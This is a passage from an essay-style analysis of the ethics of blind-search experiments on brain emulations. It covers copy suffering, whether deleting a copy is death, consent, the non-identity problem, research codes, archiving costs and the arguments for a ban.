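Suffering could also raise a score. An anxious variant might check every answer twice and win the round. It would then become the new baseline, and all 1,000 variants in the next round would start out anxious. Unlike the suffering of a low-scoring variant, which ends with the round, a winner's could pass to every later copy. An operator who cared only about ability would have no reason to look for this suffering.

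Experimenters who looked for suffering could ask the copies how they felt and watch for brain activity that accompanies pain in people. Bradley and Saad warn that this may fail when a brain is far outside the normal human range, because nobody would know how to interpret it. A company also has more reason to prevent the appearance of suffering than the suffering itself. Painkillers might dull the abilities being tested, and removing pain from the model would probably impair the emulation. Gizmodo adds that a virtual environment might be too boring, which would affect the unaltered copies as well.

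### Whether deletion is death

Restarting before every session also means that a round ends with 100,000 separate minds, plus 10,000 from testing the baseline. If deleting each of them were a death like any other, one round would cause nearly two-thirds as many deaths as occur worldwide on an ordinary day. The experimenters could avoid most of these deletions by running each variant's 100 sessions in a row, but practice and fatigue would then affect the scores again.

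The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in the 1980s that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person today to the same person next year. On this view, a deleted copy has lost very little if a saved state from an hour earlier still exists. Hanson likens the loss to forgetting an evening. Similarly, some sedatives used in hospitals leave patients awake and talking during a procedure that they won't remember afterwards, and people don't think the person who talked to the surgeon has died. But pain during the procedure still matters, and so would a copy's pain in the hour before it was deleted.

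The opposing view is that a copy becomes a separate person as soon as its experiences diverge. A woman who dies is still dead if her identical twin survives, however alike they were. The sedated patient's brain carries on after the procedure and later wakes up, but nothing continues from the deleted copy's last moment. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* finds that even people who favor emulation are split. Some hold that ending any branch is a death, while others think identity consists mainly of memories, so deleting a branch can be acceptable as long as the memories persist.

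Surveys don't settle the matter. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of academic philosophers, about 35% thought someone would survive a teletransporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate from new matter, and about 40% thought the person would die. About 54% thought replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 28% thought the person would survive. Neither question covers a case where one copy lives on while another ends. Kent also suggests that the concept of personal identity could change. Before anyone knew about DNA, a man who accepted the role of a child's father, and whom the mother accepted, might have counted as the father. Then biologists discovered a further fact that many people care about. A future science of consciousness might similarly change the concept of personal identity, in either direction.

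In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson avoids the question of inner experience. He argues that deleting the last copy of an emulated person should count as murder because it deprives society of an irreplaceable store of knowledge and experience. Deleting one of several copies seems at worst like property damage, since someone could restore it from a backup. A court could apply this rule, but it fits the search badly because it would give the least protection to the most damaged variants, whose knowledge nobody would miss.

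### What the copies might think

In 2008 Shulman and Hanson debated whether copies would accept being replaced. Shulman imagined millions of copies of one programmer, Alice, all expert in a programming language that had just become obsolete. The company that owned the hardware was about to evict them to make room for copies of Bob, who knew the new language. Shulman called this the genocide of a tightly knit group, and thought the Alices would submit to it only if somebody had powerful ways to control them.

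Hanson replied that ordinary people in poor societies had accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive old, and that "when life is cheap, death is cheap as well." To prevent revolts, he suggested that owners could replace the copies gradually, let other copies of the same person shut them down, or promise them retirement in a slow and inexpensive virtual world.

Hanson's history shows that people can get used to a great deal, but it is weak evidence that those deaths did little harm, and most people now regard them as atrocities. Shulman's example also shows a gap in the comparison with a forgotten evening. That comparison depends on somebody waking up the next day, and no Alice does once the company has evicted them all. The losing variants in a round are in much the same position, since the experimenters have no further use for any copy of them.

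### An hour, a year and an altered mind

The case that best suits Parfit's view is an unaltered copy of the baseline that takes a one-hour test and is then deleted. The copy has learned a few puzzles, and everything else about it survives in the saved state. Someone who thinks each copy is a separate person has to say that an adult with decades of remembered life has died. If death is bad because of the future it takes away, running for only an hour doesn't make the copy's death less bad. Bradley and Saad note that it could even be worse than an ordinary death, because a digital person might otherwise have lived indefinitely.

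After a year, the two views are much closer together. The copy will have made friends, changed its mind and perhaps fallen in love with someone the saved state has never met. A patient who lost a year of memory would regard it as a serious injury, unlike a forgotten evening. Parfit's kind of continuity comes in degrees, so no particular day separates acceptable deletion from killing. This is awkward for the search, because year-long trials are the best protection against slow damage, but they would also produce the copies that are hardest to justify deleting.

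Suppose a change leaves a variant with the baseline's memories but a different temperament, different loyalties and no interest in the people it used to love. The baseline's survival is then little comfort, even on Parfit's view, because the baseline no longer resembles the variant. Deleting this variant after an hour might destroy more than deleting an unaltered copy after a month.

The experimenters can easily reduce that loss by keeping the short file that describes a variant's change, which lets them recreate the variant as it was when it first woke up. If they delete the variant after an hour, it loses only that hour, as an unaltered copy would. On the view that copies are separate persons, keeping the file does not reduce the loss, because recreating the variant would produce somebody else.

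It is also unclear whether a file that nobody intends to run preserves anyone. A stored description of a person might deserve little more concern than an unused embryo, or much more, since the person has already lived.

### Deleting, pausing and archiving

A paused copy feels nothing, and if someone resumes it a century later, it will continue mid-thought. Being paused in a chip's memory is no different for the copy from being archived on a disk, but archiving is far cheaper for the owner because a copy paused in memory still occupies its chips.

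According to Live Science, Sandberg thinks death usually combines several evils, including suffering and the irreversible end of experience and identity. An emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup loses only what happened since the backup, which he calls a partial death. Archiving a copy at the end of its session would avoid even that loss, if somebody eventually ran the copy again.

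The cost of keeping copies depends on how many the experimenters keep. If an hour changes 1% of the stored data, as assumed earlier, keeping one copy from each of the 1,000 variants would cost about $10 million a year, a little over 1% of the price of a round at five times human speed. Keeping all 100,000 copies for a year would cost more than the round.

Archiving is better value for copies that have lived longer. Even if 30 finalists had changed so much in a year that each needed a full record, storing them would cost $29 million a year, compared with $2.1 billion for the trial. Alternatively, the finalists could take turns running on one machine, much as in Hanson's slow retirement. At five times human speed, each would live for about two subjective months a year, minus the time lost in loading, and the machine would cost $350 million a year to run.

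Recreating a copy by rerunning its recorded session has a moral drawback as well as the technical ones. Kent asks whether repeating exactly the same life N times counts N times or only once. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs of a program produce twice as much experience as one. If they are right, recovering a copy that had spent its hour in terror would put someone through the same hour again.

Bradley and Saad are skeptical of backups. They ask how a company would decide when to make one, and what would ensure that nobody eventually destroyed it. They also argue that making more copies to avoid wrongful deaths means the company wrongfully creates more people. This last argument is weaker for an archive of copies that already exist. The worry that a backup will eventually be destroyed is harder to answer, because companies go bankrupt and a promise to store someone indefinitely depends on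 whoever has to pay for the storage next.

An archived copy could still benefit later. Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping the early states of artificial minds so that a richer and safer society could compensate them. A damaged variant might also be fairly easy to treat, because the experimenters know exactly what they changed and have more complete records than any doctor has had for a human patient. If they had raised its dopamine, they could restore the old level and leave its memories of the session in place. Nobody knows how well a repaired brain would make sense of memories formed in the altered one.

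For a copy in severe distress that nobody could relieve, deletion may be kinder than archiving. Bradley and Saad accept that this could be a company's best defense for destroying Emma's earlier versions, but the company would have to concede that it had made their lives worse than death. Archives can also be stolen, and a thief could run the archived people any number of times, for any purpose. Bostrom and Shulman compare the piracy of digital minds to kidnapping. Encryption would reduce that risk, but somebody would have to keep the key to wake the copies later.

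## Consent and the conditions for permitting such experiments

Consent can make an otherwise seriously wrong act acceptable. A surgeon who cuts someone open relies on it, and so does a boxer who breaks an opponent's nose. If the person who was copied wanted the experiments to happen, that might excuse much of what they do to the copies.

Suppose a mathematician has had herself emulated, and her emulation agrees to be the baseline for a round of 1,000 variants. The argument that her agreement covers every variant has three premises:

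1. The baseline agrees to the round freely, knowing what it involves.
2. Each variant starts with the baseline's memories and intentions, including this decision.
3. Anyone who remembers making a decision and still stands by it has agreed to it.

It would follow that every variant has agreed.

Hanson considered a contract lawyer who must decide whether someone may pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job and her spouse, and the copy would start from scratch. He thought she could plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he added that copies can accept the "terms" of their lives before they exist, including how much money they start with and that they will end when they can no longer pay to live.

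This kind of agreement is better than a parent's consent on behalf of a child, because the copy remembers giving it. The mathematician can also agree before anyone changes her, which avoids a difficulty that Bradley and Saad raise about Emma, the emulation built from thousands of averaged scans. Emma's makers could ask for her consent only after years of shaping her into someone able to give it, so she could never have agreed to the shaping.

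### Knowing what one is agreeing to

The experimenters could tell the mathematician her odds, again assuming that one variant in 20 is in severe distress and that nobody stops it early. If she considers herself equally likely to wake up as any of the round's 110,000 copies, altered or not, she has about a one-in-22 chance of waking up in severe distress and about a one-in-1,100 chance of waking up as the winning variant.

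Nobody could tell her what the distress would be like, because the experimenters wouldn't know what their changes would do. Volunteers in early drug trials also accept unknown effects, but animal tests have usually narrowed the possibilities. Bradley and Saad argue that the standard for informed consent should rise when a treatment would do severe harm and isn't mainly for the subject's benefit. Doctors already ask for much stronger evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure.

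The mathematician might also be agreeing on other people's behalf without noticing. Hanson's lawyer decides as the original, who keeps her spouse whatever happens to the copy. The mathematician may likewise picture herself going home while somebody else takes the tests. It would help to tell her that every copy made from her saved state will take part in the round, and then ask her again just before saving it.

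### Learning which copy one is

A variant may change its mind about consenting once it wakes up. The mathematician accepted a risk before the round, but afterwards one copy knows that it is having a panic attack and that any benefit will go to somebody else. Similarly, shipwrecked sailors might all sincerely agree to draw lots for who leaves an overloaded lifeboat, and the loser might still refuse to jump.

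Some psychiatric patients bind their future selves by signing instructions that ask doctors to treat them during a later episode even if they object at the time. But they do this for their own good, and the search is not for the good of the variants that lose. Research volunteers can normally leave at any time, whatever they signed. The third premise therefore holds only if each variant still agrees with the decision after waking up, so the experimenters have to ask each one.

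Saved states make a consent requirement easy to evade. If a variant refuses, the experimenters can restart it from its saved state and ask again in a friendlier tone. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of getting a yes, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of getting at least one, and the copy that agrees won't remember the refusals. A refusal should therefore apply to every later copy of the same variant.

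### Changes that take away consent or produce it

Some variants would be unable to refuse an experiment because they could no longer speak or follow a question. Gizmodo quotes Sandberg's concern that an emulation might have rights and a life not worth experiencing, yet be unable to express its wishes. Other variants might talk normally but fail to keep a risk in mind long enough to weigh it.

A change could also make a variant more willing to take part. For example, more dopamine might leave a copy eager to continue an experiment that the baseline would have stopped. Bostrom and Shulman hold that informed consent doesn't reliably protect artificial minds, even ones as capable as a human adult, if someone has engineered them to consent. They also advise against making minds that would probably suffer badly, even if those minds would say they were glad to have been made.

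Bradley and Saad discuss an extreme case from the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza, a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe. Its designers gave it a strong desire to dive into the sun and send back data, and it joyfully endorses that desire. Some philosophers think it's permissible to create such willing servants. Bradley and Saad doubt it, partly because the designers may have denied the probe a fair chance to question its values. They also think it would be wrong to create copies of Emma merely for testing, even if being tested was what the copies wanted most.

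Selection in a blind search can produce consent even if nobody intends it to. A variant that refuses its tests gets no score, so every new baseline comes from the variants that cooperated. The mathematician's own agreement in the first round is good evidence of what she wants, but by the twenty-fifth round, the baseline's agreement may show little more than that 24 rounds of selection have removed reluctant variants.

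The experimenters could show the original, unaltered mathematician how a variant was doing and ask whether she would want to continue in that condition. She would know the variant better than most guardians know the patients they speak for. But the experimenters presumably chose her partly for her enthusiasm, so someone independent should also be able to stop the session.

### A damaged volunteer or somebody new

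A variant with slightly more dopamine is much like the mathematician after she takes a pill. The variant is a research subject, and if her earlier consent covers any variant, it covers this one. But a variant with her memories and a different temperament and loyalties may be a new person. She would then have consented for somebody else, and under research rules even parents can't volunteer their children for dangerous experiments that won't help the children.

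Another defense of creating a new person is that the alternative was never to make this variant at all, so if its existence is worth having, it seems to have nothing to complain about. This raises what philosophers call the non-identity problem, which is whether an act can wrong someone who would not exist without it. Parfit's best-known example is a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a baby. If she waited, she could give a child a better start in life, but it would be a different child. Waiting would not have been better for the child she has now, yet most people think she has a reason to wait.

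Bradley and Saad reject this defense of Emma's makers, citing several philosophers who have argued that benefits don't cancel wrongs in this way. One of them, James Woodward, imagined an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race. The plane crashes, so the refusal saves his life, but the airline still wronged him. Similarly, a variant could have a claim against the people who terrified it, even if it would not otherwise have existed.

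The defense also requires that the variant's existence be good on balance. Eighty good years can outweigh a terrible hour, but a variant that wakes up terrified and ends an hour later has no good experiences to outweigh the terror. The defense works better for a cheerful variant that is a little slow at puzzles, but creating that variant needs the least justification.

Whether anyone has grounds for complaint may even depend on the order of two steps in a program. If the experimenters start a copy and then alter it, the change happens to someone who already exists, so the non-identity problem doesn't arise. If they alter the file before starting it, nobody is awake to be harmed by the change. It would be strange if a gap of a few milliseconds made that difference.

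Consent and the non-identity argument cannot both justify creating the same variant. If the variant is still the mathematician, her consent may count, but the experimenters have damaged someone who could have woken up unharmed. The non-identity argument may apply if the variant is somebody else, but that person has agreed to nothing. A supporter of the search could use consent to defend mild changes and non-identity to defend drastic ones, but this would not cover mildly altered variants that changed their minds or drastically altered ones whose short existence was bad.

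### Research rules written for people with one body

Rules for medical research offer a more practical starting point. *The Nuremberg Code*, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, calls voluntary consent "absolutely essential". It requires researchers to build on animal experiments, avoid unnecessary suffering and keep the risk in proportion to the importance of the problem. The *Belmont Report*, which a US national commission published in 1979, adds that researchers should choose subjects fairly. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), last revised in October 2024, also requires approval from an independent ethics committee, which can suspend a study.

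Most of the Nuremberg Code applies to emulations with little change. The Nuremberg judges required that experiments yield results researchers couldn't get by other means, and ruled out experiments that were "random and unnecessary". Blind changes to an emulation are random, but the judges probably didn't mean to forbid a carefully planned search. The requirement that there be no other means is a bigger obstacle, because an employer who wants cleverer workers can copy an abler person or use artificial intelligence.

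The Belmont commission warned against choosing subjects because they are easily available, in a weak position or easy to manipulate. All three descriptions fit an emulation when the same party owns both it and the hardware it runs on.

The Declaration of Helsinki's rules on people who cannot consent would exclude much of the search for better variants. Researchers may include such people only if the study is likely to benefit them personally or carries minimal risk and burden, and should respect their objections even when somebody else has consented for them. These rules usually apply to patients who are already confused or unconscious. A variant would lose its capacity to consent because of the experiment, but that does not seem to be a reason to protect it less.

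Other rules assume that a subject has one body. Someone who leaves a drug trial goes home, and the drug wears off. A variant has nowhere to go, and the change remains part of its brain. Withdrawal therefore has to mean that somebody reverses the change, archives the variant or gives it a life elsewhere. If withdrawal means deletion, a frightened variant has a strong reason to say that it wants to continue.

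The Nuremberg judges also ruled out experiments that researchers expect to cause death or disabling injury, except perhaps where the researchers are subjects themselves. An emulated scientist who experiments on her own copies might claim this exception. Its likely purpose is to make researchers careful by exposing them to the same danger, which works only if the scientist who approves the experiment is also at risk. If she stays unaltered while her copies are damaged, she is in much the same position as any other experimenter.

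Whether the ban on fatal experiments applies to copies depends on whether deleting a copy is a death. The ban on disabling injury is easier to apply, since a variant can be disabled for as long as it runs, even if a healthy copy is in storage.

### Losing control of a saved state

A volunteer's right to withdraw gives her little protection if other people hold her saved state. *Lena*, a short story that the writer qntm published online in 2021, is written as an encyclopedia article about the first runnable scan of a human brain, taken from a willing volunteer named Miguel Acevedo. Copies of the scan spread without his permission, and American courts rule that he has no right to control them. He comes to regard the scan as the greatest mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted.

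Each new copy wakes up as the man he was on the day of the scan, excited and ready to cooperate, which is partly why users value it. Together the copies live for more than 152 billion subjective years.

The story is fiction, but it describes a real gap in the argument from prior consent. A copy started from a saved state doesn't know if its original has since changed her mind. Unless told, it will sincerely agree each time it is run, with the hopes and ignorance she had on the day it was saved. In the search, the experimenters could tell each copy on waking what has happened since, including how earlier copies fared and whether the original still approves. The tests would remain comparable if every copy got the same message, though some copies would refuse to take part.

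Hanson worried in 1994 that an upload who lost one copy to pirates might end up with millions of stolen copies, tortured into working as slaves. He thought uploads might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroyed their contents if anyone broke in. A laboratory could encrypt the saved state and divide the key between itself, the volunteer and an outside organization, so that the laboratory couldn't start a copy alone. But the state has to be readable while the emulation is running, and a dishonest operator could copy it then.

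### Who would volunteer

A destructive scan alone would put most people off. Live Science compares it to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Anyone who also agreed to the search for improvements would have to accept that many copies would be deleted and most would be left damaged. Shulman expected owners to look for a mixture of productivity, suitable values and suitable views about personal identity. He suggested that a soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could carry on her projects.

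People who would consent to such experiments are probably rare, but the experimenters need only one. Suppose one person in 100 would accept the scan, one in 100 of those would also accept the deletions, and one in 10 of those would also accept the damage. That would be one person in 100,000, or about 80,000 people worldwide.

Consent usually protects people partly by making it hard to recruit subjects for dangerous studies. Researchers who need 1,000 subjects have to persuade 1,000 people, most of whom will turn down an unreasonable risk. If subjects can be copied, the single most willing person can supply all 1,000. Bostrom and Shulman warn of the same problem in the labor market, where one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Experimenters could restore some of the protection by asking a panel of ordinary people whether they would accept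 the same terms, though the panel would have less reason than real subjects to think hard about the answer.

Another suggestion is to scan the preserved brains of people who have already died. They would have no remaining years to risk, so the scan would select less strongly for recklessness, and the laboratory could begin with those known to have been cautious. But people who pay for preservation hope to wake up and live, and they haven't agreed to an experiment. Someone would have to revive them before asking for their consent, and by then they would depend on the laboratory for everything.

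Free consent would be even rarer if competition pushed emulations' wages down to the cost of their hardware. An emulation that must join an experiment to pay for its next month of hardware isn't choosing freely in the sense the Nuremberg judges required. A basic safeguard would be to recruit only emulations whose hardware is already paid for, whether or not they take part.

### What the conditions would cost

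Several conditions could make the search less objectionable. Under the same guesses as before, a round of 1,000 variants run at five times human speed costs $0.8 billion and yields a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Each row below changes one thing about that round.

| Condition | Assumption | Cost to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Animals first | 20 rounds on emulated mice | $33 million, once |
| Smaller changes | A third of the original size | Gain falls to 0.15 |
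| Stopping at signs of distress | 200 variants stopped | Gain falls to 0.17 |
| A right to stop | 500 variants leave | Gain falls to 0.14 |
| Archiving | One copy of each variant | $10 million a year |
| Outside review | 20 reviewers for a year, and an observer in one session in 20 | $48 million |

Testing changes first on animals, or on single brain regions, would show which ones cause seizures before any person was at risk. These tests wouldn't reveal a change that damages someone's judgment or affection for their children, and the animals might suffer.

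Smaller changes seem to offer the best tradeoff. At a third of the original size, the average loss falls from 0.5 standard deviations to about 0.06. About 710 of the 1,000 variants would still be worse than the baseline, but only about seven would be worse by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Variants this close to normal would more often be able to consent, and their signs of distress would be easier to read. The experimenters should also prefer changes they can undo, such as adjusting a setting rather than deleting cells, though undoing a change wouldn't erase what the copy learned or suffered in the meantime.

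Monitoring can be overcautious, because stopping 200 variants at the slightest sign of trouble barely reduces the gain as long as the most distressed variants aren't also the most able. If anxiety raises scores, as it might, this rule would reduce the gain more, but it would also be more important.

A right to stop would be a similarly small burden even if half the variants used it, but those that left would need another organization to run or store them. Chomanski argues that someone is extremely vulnerable when only one other party can provide what they need to flourish and is free to withhold it. By this standard, a variant would be less vulnerable if several independent organizations had agreed to take any copy that wanted to leave. At $350 million a year to run one emulation at human speed, most of these organizations could offer only storage or occasional time on a shared machine.

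Permanent archiving costs more than the table suggests. A fund earning 3% a year would need about $333 million to pay $10 million a year forever, although falling storage prices would reduce that amount. BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand a right to be run from time to time. Running each of the 1,000 copies for one subjective day a year would cost $192 million annually.

Outside review would be difficult mainly because the copies run fast and in private. At five times human speed, a variant could complete all its sessions in 20 hours, before a committee met. Emulated observers could keep up, and the table allows for 5,000 hours of their time. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports any crime and then forgets everything else it saw. The inspector would also be a mind created for a job and then reset, so it would need to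 consent too.

There is little established practice to build on. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes research on brain emulation, is developing an ethics framework that covers informed consent and researchers' duties over time. A related problem has already come up with organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue that researchers grow from human cells, even though no one has grown one remotely like a person. The Asilomar Conference's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) argues that existing oversight falls short, and asks what donors should know about how researchers might use their cells.

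Together, the conditions in the table would add about a tenth to the cost of a first round, or about half with a permanent archive. If the changes were a third as large and half the variants left, the gain would still be about 0.14. If these guesses are anywhere near right, it would be hard to believe an operator who claimed it couldn't afford such safeguards.

### The case for a ban

The conditions could still fail to protect the copies. Nobody can ask a variant for consent before making it, and monitoring may miss suffering unlike ordinary human suffering. Chomanski notes that the philosopher Thomas Metzinger favors banning all research on artificial consciousness, because it might cause enormous suffering that nobody recognizes. John Basl prefers measures to reduce the risk. Bradley and Saad argue for a strong presumption against creating and aligning emulations like Emma, and for delay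 until someone resolves the ethical problems. They think this holds even if there is only a 1% chance that an emulation's interests matter as much as an ordinary person's.

The benefits also look small relative to the harm. A round of experiments might add 3 IQ points, and other methods could add more. Bostrom and Shulman accept that some limited harms to digital minds might be justified where similar treatment of people would be. But they think fewer such exceptions may be justified for digital minds, since it may be easier to design ones that do the same work without suffering.

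Supporters of the search can point out that people already take serious risks for others. In 2021, British researchers deliberately infected healthy young volunteers with the coronavirus to study it. If a few cleverer emulations helped cure a major disease or make advanced artificial intelligence safe, eleven years of mostly mild impairment, spread over many short sessions, might be a small harm by comparison. It would also be odd to let a woman take a stimulant but forbid her emulation to try a slightly different dopamine setting for an hour.

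Operators may also argue that if they don't run the search, someone less scrupulous will. Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning helps create the race that operators fear, since every company can say the same about the others. They think the leading company has a special duty not to make the race worse. They also think anyone who proposes to harm a few for the good of many should expect skepticism, because people have so often used that argument to excuse atrocities.

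The case for a ban is strongest for large blind changes, because they would leave many variants unable to consent and smaller changes would give nearly the same gain. The case is much weaker for small, reversible changes to a willing person who can stop the experiment. A law could ban the first kind and license the second, much as drug regulators do, although a licensed company with a lot of hardware could secretly exceed what its license allows.

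People who want strict rules disagree about who should enforce them. Some favor heavy regulation or a single owner of the technology, so that nobody rushes the search. Chomanski prefers competing institutions, because a copy controlled by a single authority could not seek help from another. He imagines a genie offering a man the chance to give a frozen embryo a life, on condition that the man alone controls a device that can rewrite the child's personality or kill it. Accepting would be fine if everyone were perfectly just, but clearly wrong if everyone were a sadist. Chomanski concludes that whether creating emulations is acceptable depends on what stops other people from abusing such power.

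A ban in one country might not last. Shulman thought an economy of emulations could double within weeks, so a country that allowed emulations to be exploited might soon overpower one that didn't. He proposed that rival countries enforce treaties with joint teams of emulated inspectors, whom their governments would regularly reset to an earlier state so that they couldn't carry secrets home.

Enforcement would be easiest early on. As long as one emulation needs 20,000 chips, which draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, a large search would be hard to hide. If later improvements let an emulation run on a few hundred chips, inspectors would have many more buildings to check.
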